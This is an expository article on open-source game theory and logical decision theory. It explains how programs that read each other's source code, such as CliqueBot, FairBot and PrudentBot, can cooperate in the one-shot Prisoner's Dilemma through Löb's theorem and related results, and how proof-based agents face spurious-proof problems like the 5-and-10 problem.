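# Open-source game theory and logical decision theory: cooperation between programs that know each other's source code

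## Why would a program cooperate with a copy of itself?

Open-source game theory is the study of games between computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move. Economists and computer scientists began this work in the 1980s. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories of rational choice in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. LDT took shape around 2009 in online discussions about how an artificial agent should decide, and it takes up an older philosophical dispute about which consequences an agent should attribute to its choice. Both lead to cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the standard analysis leads to defection.

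The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, and each either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. In the table below, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your opponent cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If your opponent defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better against either move, so game theorists say it dominates. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. "One-shot" means that they play once and never meet again, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The payoffs already include everything the players care about, so kindness is not a further reason to cooperate.

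### The choice against a twin

Suppose you know that your opponent is a twin that runs the same decision algorithm as you on the same input. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Defecting therefore earns an agent $1,000 more whatever her twin does, yet each receives $999,000 less if both defect than if both cooperate.

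What the agent should do depends on how she works out the consequences of each option. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best causal effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. Her act has no effect in the other room, so she gives the twin some fixed probability p of cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) calculate the expected payoffs from the table in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Cooperating yields 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2p. Defecting yields 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so the CDT agent and her twin both defect.

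An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Cooperating would be evidence that her twin also cooperates, which means a payoff of 2, while defecting would indicate a payoff of 1, so she cooperates. However, an EDT agent who is already certain that she will defect never considers cooperating, because she gives it probability zero and so cannot ask what it would indicate.

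Functional decision theory (FDT), the version of LDT that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also leads to cooperation. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. The function returns the same output in both rooms, so she gets 2 if it returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect".

FDT is mathematically closer to CDT than to EDT, because FDT and CDT both use an operation devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The operation, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to x, cuts X off from its usual causes, and recomputes only what is downstream of it. An EDT agent chooses the a that maximises expected payoff given that her act is a. A CDT agent chooses the a that maximises expected payoff given do(act = a), and the twin's move is not downstream of her act. An FDT agent uses do(output of her decision function = a) instead, and both her move and the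 twin's are downstream of that output.

Many decision theorists side with CDT here. They accept that cooperating twins end up richer, but argue that the agent cannot affect her twin's move and that, given that move, she would have earned $1,000 more by defecting. Soares and Fallenstein object to holding the twin's move fixed. Two identical deterministic agents cannot make different moves, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 could never occur, yet the CDT calculation gives them weight. Their alternative has its own problem, since it requires the agent to suppose that her algorithm returns an output that it may be logically unable to return.

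The argument from sameness is older than these theories. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that players who know that they are both rational should be able to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's later version of the argument, that the other player will reach the same decision just as "two good students given the same sum to calculate" reach the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and thought that knowing that the other player is similarly able was enough to support it. Few decision theorists would agree. The twin case does not need this assumption, because the agent knows that the two algorithms are the same.

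### When the twin is imperfect

Agents rarely face exact copies of themselves, but Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that the problem arises only with perfect predictors or perfect copies. In one of their examples, an opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. In another, an artificial agent plays against its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy.

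Let q be the probability that the opponent's move matches yours. If you cooperate, you get 2 when the moves match and 0 when they do not, for an average of 2q. If you defect, you get 1 when the moves match and 3 when they do not, for an average of q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperation is better when 2q > 3 − 2q, or q > 0.75.

| Chance of a match (q) | Cooperate (2q) | Defect (3 − 2q) |
|---|---|---|
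| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. With the dollar amounts above, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × q and defecting is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q, so cooperating is better when q is above 0.5005. This threshold is barely above chance because mutual cooperation is worth so much more than the extra $1,000 from defecting.

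This assumes that the match depends on the agent's algorithm, so that q stays the same whichever move the algorithm selects. A record of matching moves is not enough to establish that. For example, an opponent might ignore what you do and defect 80% of the time. If you have always defected, your moves have matched in 80% of your games. But if you switched to cooperating, the opponent would still cooperate only 20% of the time, and you would average 0.4 instead of the 1.4 you get by defecting. The CDT calculation, with p equal to 0.2, is correct against this opponent, and an FDT agent who knew the facts would use it too.

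### Dependence on a shared function

So FDT needs a way to tell the two kinds of matching apart. Yudkowsky and Soares start with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one screen can be fairly sure of seeing it on the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. The dependence is weaker, but still exists, if a cosmic ray upsets one of the circuits or a predictor's model of the agent is flawed.

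In their contrasting case, the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. The match is a coincidence, so if the buyer in Paris had picked a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) argues that ordinary causal reasoning cannot fully explain why two calculators agree, even if it takes into account shared history such as a common factory. In its example, one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both machines and know their full physical state, but you have not done the multiplication. Someone tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. In an ordinary causal diagram, once you know the full state of both machines, their common origin gives you no further information, so the two screens should be independent. You would then give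 each screen a 50% chance of showing 669186, and a 25% chance that both do. The 25% is wrong because the screens will agree. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the output of the abstract computation, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about the answer and is not meant to imply that the computation exists as an object.

The distinction matters because EDT, which also recommends cooperating with a twin, does not use it. In a standard problem called the smoking lesion, a lesion causes people to love smoking and, separately, gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent, on the usual reading, gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision function or contain a model of it, so a different output would not change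 the lesion. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her own craving already has this evidence and learns nothing more from smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares give clear verdicts on calculators, twins and lesions, but they have no general procedure for finding such dependences, and their formula takes a diagram of them as given. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a full statement of FDT would also require a theory of algorithmic similarity. The case of the imperfect twin requires such a theory.

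### Three versions of the theory

The LDT family has three main members. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summarizes timeless decision theory (TDT) as choosing as though you controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. A TDT agent chooses the output of the computation it is now running, with its present inputs, so it picks an act. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), uses an algorithm that has its own source code and takes all its memories and sense data as input. The algorithm chooses an output by tracing the effects through every program that calls it or a logical equivalent. The theory is called updateless because the algorithm never discards possibilities that its input seems to exclude. Dai's first version chose the output for one input at a time. A later revision chooses a whole policy,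 a complete plan from inputs to outputs, because copies with different inputs may need to act differently. In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses the output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give equations for FDT that range over acts, though they prefer a version that ranges over policies. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat policy selection and reasoning about logical counterfactuals as separate insights. Only the second matters in the twin case. Twins receive the same input, so agents of all three kinds cooperate.

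### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then makes the player's move. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on an observation, going back to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

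*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 had already presented programs that work the same way, and Tennenholtz showed that two such programs form an equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues named the program CliqueBot.

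To compare its opponent with itself, CliqueBot needs its own source code, and at first sight it cannot contain that. A program that included its full text as a quotation would have to be longer than itself. The solution is a technique called quining. The program stores a template of its text with a gap in it, and then fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. Here is a complete CliqueBot in the programming language Python, where "opponent" holds the other program's text:

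```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nmove = "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
me = t % t
move = "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

The first line stores the template, in which %r marks the gap. The second line fills the gap with the quoted template, producing the exact text of all three lines. The third line makes the comparison. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this kind of self-reference is possible for computable functions in general.

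Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. Suppose your opponent has submitted CliqueBot. If you submit it too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and you get 2. If you submit anything else, the comparison fails and your opponent's program defects. You then get 1 if your program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so you have no reason to change. CliqueBot is also safe against every opponent, because it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate back.

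Reading source code makes cooperation stable in the program game, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by switching, because no program earns more than 1 against an opponent that always defects.

CliqueBot's cooperation is also hard to achieve in practice. If a programmer changes the name "me" to "self" everywhere in the program above, including inside the template, the new version and the old one will defect against each other, although both follow the same rule. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. The programmer could add a list of other acceptable source codes, but as Barasz and colleagues point out, someone would then have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

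When CliqueBot finds a match, its opponent is a twin running the same code on the same input. In Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma, the agent knows from the start that she faces a twin, but a program that reads code has to find out. Comparing characters is a poor way to do so, because programs with different texts can behave alike. Logical decision theory does not solve this problem. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a UDT agent could recognise its own algorithm when the opponent's copy is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured, and they have no answer. A program could try to prove from its opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate, instead of checking whether the two are the same.

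## How can two differently written programs prove that they will cooperate?

CliqueBot compares the two programs' texts. The simplest alternative is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. But if both players do this, your program runs your opponent's, which runs yours, and so on, and neither ever makes a move. Searching for a proof about the opponent seems circular in the same way, because the opponent's move may depend on what it can prove about you.

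Vladimir Slepnev posed this problem as a puzzle in a 2010 online post, *AI cooperation in practice*. Programs A and B each know both programs' source code. A checks every possible proof up to some very large length. If it finds a proof that A and B return the same value, it returns 1, which stands for cooperation. Otherwise it returns 0. B works in the same way, possibly with a different proof system and length limit. The puzzle formalised a strategy that Yudkowsky had proposed: cooperate if and only if you expect that the other player will cooperate if and only if you do. Until then, people could make this strategy work only for programs that recognised copies of themselves. Slepnev offered a tentative proof that A and B both return 1.

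Several readers of the post confused what is true with what a program can prove. Suppose B always returns 0. If A found a proof that the two values match, A would return 1 and the values would differ, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A reliable proof system contains no such proof, so A returns 0. The values then match, but A can't prove this within its length limit.

### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard system of axioms and rules for reasoning about whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, which can be encoded as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program does and about proofs in PA itself. Logicians write □S for the sentence "PA has a proof of S". *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) stresses that □S is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear inside a PA proof, while "PA proves S" is a claim that we make about PA from outside.

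If you trust PA, you believe □S → S ("if S is provable in PA, then S") for every sentence S. PA itself proves this implication only for sentences that it can prove anyway. This follows from Löb's theorem, published in 1955, by which PA proves S whenever it proves □S → S.

The theorem is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that PA proves □S → S, and add "S is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA has no proof of S, since such a proof would make S true. If PA has no proof of S, the new axiom cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. "S is false" therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves S.

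### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues apply Löb's theorem to a program called FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. They credit Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, and they also give a proof for two FairBots that different people have written separately. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of the following lines:

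1. (□A → B) and (□B → A)
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B)
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B)
4. □(A and B) → (A and B)
5. A and B

Line 1 follows from the source code. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves that FairBot 1 does, which gives □A → B, and the same reasoning about FairBot 1 gives □B → A. Line 2 combines these: if both proofs exist, both programs cooperate. Line 3 holds because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. Lines 2 and 3 give line 4. Line 4 has the form □S → S, where S is "A and B", so Löb's theorem gives line 5. PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, and each FairBot finds the proof it needs.

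This argument does not require the two programs to have the same source code. The FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and they can even use different formal systems. They will cooperate if both systems prove everything that some common system proves, and the argument works in that common system. For example, a FairBot that uses PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent will cooperate with one that uses PA with an added axiom that PA is inconsistent.

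Two FairBots cooperate with each other because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects only when it finds none. Mutual defection also looks consistent with this code at first, because both would defect if neither could find such a proof. As Oesterheld explains in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), the argument does not depend on what the moves mean. Suppose that a program plays heads if it can prove that its opponent plays heads, and plays tails otherwise. Two such programs both play heads, even if "heads" means "defect", so the outcome depends on which move they try to prove.

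FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound (it proves only true statements), the opponent does cooperate. No program can therefore earn more than 2 against FairBot. A second FairBot earns exactly 2, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

### PrudentBot

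FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 2 when it could safely have defected and earned 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and defend their view with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and risk infecting your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is CooperateBot. Going out counts as cooperating because it helps the virus spread, but few people would infect their friends just because the virus hadn't made them sicker.

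Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. The second condition excludes opponents that would cooperate whatever PrudentBot did.

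PrudentBot needs to look at how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose instead that a program acted only on what PA can prove about its opponent's move against it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the program has no basis for treating the two opponents differently and must cooperate with both.

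PrudentBot's check against DefectBot needs PA+1 because it involves a proof search that fails. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so this would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot do. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against itself. With PA+1, the second check succeeds in both cases, and Löb's theorem leads to cooperation as before.

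The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column (2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator).

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
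| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program here except against CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No program is best against every possible opponent.

### Proofs with a length limit

FairBot as defined above cannot be run, because no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. A practical version, FairBot_k, checks every proof of up to k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Two such programs would both defect if each had to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on, because no proof of k symbols could contain the whole chain.

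Critch (2016) proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that avoids this problem. Let S_k be a statement that depends on k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with itself", and let □_k S_k mean that S_k has a proof of at most k symbols. By this theorem, if PA proves, for all k above some value, that □_k S_k → S_k, then S_k has a proof of at most k symbols whenever k is large enough. FairBot_k meets the condition because it cooperates with itself if there is a proof of at most k symbols that it will. When k is large enough, FairBot_k therefore finds such a proof and cooperates with itself.

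The limit k must be large enough to hold the proof, which has to contain descriptions of the programs, the steps of the Löb argument and the number k itself. Writing k takes only about log k symbols, so the proof grows much more slowly than k and eventually fits as k increases. If the limit is too small, both searches end before they reach the proof, and both programs defect. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are large enough.

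Nobody has worked out how large that is for a standard system, and Levine lists it as an open problem. In the discussion below *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev guessed that the proof would have a length of about 10,000, which would mean trying around 2^10,000 candidates. Another commenter estimated that a computer the size of the universe could manage a limit of about 500. Slepnev suggested that a program could try promising proofs first and search exhaustively only if they failed. This could speed up cooperation, but the program would still have to finish the full search before defecting against DefectBot.

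### A computer-checked version

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilds the bounded theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Critch's theorem had relied on general assumptions about how efficiently a formal system can reason about its own proofs, including that it can verify a proof of n symbols using a second proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues instead chose a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the two moves, and proved that the second proof's length grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16 in n. This weaker bound is enough because the Löb argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

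They also settled how DupocBot and CupodBot play against each other, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is another name for FairBot_k. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When they play each other with the same limit, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever that limit is.

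The proof relies on the system's axioms treating "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot and CupodBot into each other, so they must make opposite moves when they play each other. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it cannot be the one that cooperates. It defects even though CupodBot cooperates, because there is no proof of CupodBot's cooperation within DupocBot's limit.

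The formalisation also corrected one of the 2022 examples, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Given a large enough limit, this program defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, with which Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that it cooperates. If the program found a proof of the sentence, it would defect. The condition "if I cooperate" would then be false, and in standard logic an implication with a false condition is true. So the sentence is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

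PrudentBot is harder to handle when proofs have a length limit. Its second check requires a proof that the opponent's search fails, and when every search has the same limit, there is no equivalent of moving up to PA+1. According to Duclaux and colleagues, two PrudentBots with limit k cooperate only if their system can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction within about k symbols. It is an open question in logic whether such a short proof exists.

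### Alternatives to Löb's theorem

Critch's later paper *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) gives another route to cooperation. It uses James Payor's lemma that if PA proves □(□S → S) → S, then PA proves S. Let S be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each member cooperates if it can prove □S → S, meaning that if S is provable, then S is true. When every member follows this rule, the condition of the lemma holds, so PA proves that everyone cooperates.

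The lemma is easier to prove than Löb's theorem. If S is true, then □S → S is true, because an implication with a true conclusion is true. Any proof of S in PA therefore extends to a proof of □S → S, which gives □S → □(□S → S). Combining this with the assumption □(□S → S) → S gives □S → S. Since PA proves □S → S, it also proves □(□S → S), and the assumption then gives S. The argument takes about six lines of formal logic, while Critch counts about 18 for a route that begins by proving Löb's theorem.

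Payor's lemma also applies more widely. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the lemma's proof needs only two basic rules about provability, while Löb's theorem fails in some theories of uncertain reasoning. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on small differences in the strength of the players' proof systems. It also suggests that Payor's lemma would be easier to adapt to probabilities.

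Programs can also cooperate without proofs by simulating each other, as long as the simulations eventually stop. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but sooner or later one of them cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

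The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. Against DefectBot it earns 1 − ε on average instead of 1, while DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε. Mutual cooperation gives each program 2, so defecting brings no advantage as long as ε is at most one half.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this program also cooperates with opponents that rely on proofs. The Löb argument still works against FairBot, because PA can prove that the simulating program cooperates if FairBot does. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program does not always defect against DefectBot. If PrudentBot requires only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least 1 − ε, it and the simulating program cooperate.

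## How can an agent reason about a choice it will not make, and how do proofs mislead it?

FairBot and PrudentBot search for proofs about an opponent. An agent that follows logical decision theory also has to work out what would follow from each of its own possible outputs, including those it will not return. A deterministic agent can return only one output for a given input, so any other output is logically impossible, like a wrong answer to a multiplication problem. In standard logic, an impossible condition implies every sentence. If the agent cooperates, then "if it defected, it would get 1,000" is true, and so is the same sentence with any other number.

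Philosophers call a conditional of this kind a counterpossible, and decision theorists also call it a logical counterfactual. People handle some of them easily. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equalled NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That conditional would still seem right after someone had proved that P and NP differ, but standard logic would then give no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

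The same difficulty arises when an agent reasons with probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that if an agent knows what it will do, it gives every other action probability zero, and calculating the expected payoff of any of those actions then requires dividing by zero.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

One approach is FDT's causal diagram, in which the agent sets a node for its own algorithm to each possible output in turn. Soares and Fallenstein find a second gap in this method, besides the difficulty of recognising copies of the algorithm. The agent must know what else changes when the algorithm's output changes. The answer is clear when a predictor has an accurate model of the agent. As *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes in a defence of CDT, imagining a different output from an FDT agent's function means imagining a different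 result from the predictor's model too. The answer is much less clear for a program that correlates with the agent's algorithm without referring to it, or for a player with only a rough model of the agent.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code, which compiles into the same policy for each. If changing your policy means changing only the physical result of compiling your own copy, your twin's policy stays as it was and you should defect. If it means changing how the code compiles everywhere, your twin's policy changes too and you should cooperate. Each reading gives a coherent causal graph, so the agent has to decide what changing its policy means before it can draw one.

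### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein's other attempt, proof-based UDT, does not use the graph. The agent has the source code of its own algorithm and of its environment, a program that contains the agent and computes the outcome. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks each available action. As soon as it finds that PA proves "if my algorithm returns this action, the environment returns this outcome", it takes that action. If no pair of action and outcome has such a proof, it takes the first action on its list. The agent does not have to locate its copies, because a proof about the environment covers every copy in it.

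Against a twin, the possible outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that the agent considers cooperating before defecting:

1. Outcome 3, cooperate: if the agent cooperates, its twin does too and the outcome is 2, so the agent finds no proof.
2. Outcome 3, defect: if the agent defects, its twin does too and the outcome is 1, so again it finds no proof.
3. Outcome 2, cooperate: PA proves that if the agent cooperates, the outcome is 2, so the agent cooperates.

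The second step requires an argument that PA cannot prove "if the agent defects, the outcome is 3". This sentence is vacuously true because the agent does not defect, and the search would not give the right answer if PA could prove it.

Soares and Fallenstein give a case in which the search fails. An algorithm has three possible outputs, High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. Someone uses proof-based UDT to find the algorithm's best action. PA proves that the algorithm does not return Med, and therefore that if it returned Med, the outcome would be 3. If the search checks Med before High, it picks Med.

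### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can make the same kind of mistake about itself. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of what each action would yield, stops at the first proof it finds for each, and takes the action with the higher proven payoff. PA can easily prove that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 10. But if the agent first finds a proof that taking the $10 yields 0, it takes the $5. This proof, which researchers call spurious, is valid because the agent doesn't take the $10 and a false condition implies anything.

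Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how Löb's theorem can lead to this result. Let F be "the agent takes the $5" and T be "the agent takes the $10". As before, □ means that PA has a proof. PA proves each of the following lines, provided that the agent knows enough about its search order for lines 2 and 5:

1. F → the payoff is 5
2. The agent finds the proof of line 1 (needs the search order)
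3. □F → □(not T)
4. □F → □(T → the payoff is 0)
5. □F → the agent finds the proof of "T → the payoff is 0" (needs the search order)
6. □F → F
7. F

Line 1 follows from the code of the environment. Line 3 holds because an agent that takes the $5 does not take the $10, so a proof of F yields a proof that T is false. Line 4 holds because a false T implies any payoff, including 0. An agent that has found proofs that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0 will take the $5, which gives line 6. Line 6 has the form □S → S, so Löb's theorem gives line 7. If PA is sound, the agent takes the $5.

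Lines 2 and 5 go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". The agent stops at its first proof for each action, so PA must be able to prove that a proof of "T → the payoff is 0", if there is one, comes before any proof that T leads to some other payoff. If these steps were always available, the same argument with the bills swapped would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

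Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, also costs this agent $5. In both cases, a program finds a proof of a sentence and acts on it, and that action makes the sentence true. For the FairBots, the sentence is "we both cooperate".

Demski and Garrabrant describe a simpler agent, which takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 would yield more. Löb's theorem applies to the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". If this sentence is provable, a long enough search finds the proof and the agent takes the $5, which makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, so the agent takes the $5 if its search is long enough, and searching longer doesn't help.

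### Valid proofs from a bad search

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that relies on a separate program to find proofs. The agent checks each proof and, if it is valid and shows that some action is best, takes that action. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A hostile proof searcher looks only for a proof of the sentence X: "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5".

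If X is provable, the searcher finds a proof and gives it to the agent. The agent checks it, finds no error and takes action 1. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its condition is false. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore gets only 5, even though every proof it accepted was valid.

A proof searcher can mislead the agent even if it wasn't designed to. Suppose the environment performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof that action 2 is best must include that calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 can leave it out. A programmer might reasonably program the searcher to start with actions that are likely to have short proofs, and it could then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation led to a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might choose correctly because of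 a spurious proof.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent looks at payoffs, it checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives a short argument that this works, which also applies to the two bills. Suppose PA proved that if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0. PA also proves that if the agent takes the $10, it gets 10, so PA would prove that the agent does not take the $10. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. This cannot happen if PA is sound, so the agent finds only the genuine proofs and takes the $10.

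Proof-based UDT has no separate chicken rule, but searching from the best outcome down has a similar effect. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome on the list, since a false condition implies anything. The agent checks the best outcome first, so it takes either that action, which contradicts the proof, or another action that PA has shown to lead to the best outcome, which does no harm. This is why the agent facing its twin finds no proof that defecting would earn 3. The argument applies only when the agent reasons about its own algorithm, so it does not help with the algorithm that always returns Low.

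Benson-Tilsen proved that, for one class of agents, only a search of this kind guarantees the best action. These agents know their own search order and have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one that PA proves the action would yield. The environment's code is simple enough that if PA proves a wrong payoff, it also proves the right one. PA then proves that the agent does not take the action, and therefore proves every payoff on the list, so the agent stores the first one listed. If PA proves no wrong payoff, the agent stores the true one.

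If the list for the $10 bill starts with 0 and the list for the $5 bill starts with 5, the agent takes the $5. If both lists start with 10, it takes the $10. Whenever an action's list starts too low, the agent may pass it over for one that pays less. To be sure of taking the best action whatever the true payoffs are, the agent has to start every list with the highest possible payoff.

### What the repairs cost

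No real computer can contain a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because their algorithm is meant to define the best action, not to be run. A limit on proof length would make the search finite, but Slepnev objects that nothing in the environment's code determines what the limit should be. In 2023 Christopher King described a version that needs neither an oracle nor a limit. It searches proofs in order of length until it has found a payoff for each action. If it finds a proof before then that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. Any proof that the agent won't take an action must therefore be longer than the shortest proof of that action's payoff. King later learned that the central idea was Nesov's.

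All these agents also need PA to be able to prove what each action leads to. It may be unable to when the other players are searching for proofs about the agent. In the comments on the 2011 post, Slepnev called the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial with an oracle when the agents are identical, and moderately difficult when their algorithms differ. For players with different payoffs, he wrote, "we have no foothold at all".

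The chicken rule works by preventing PA from proving what the agent will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing, since the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

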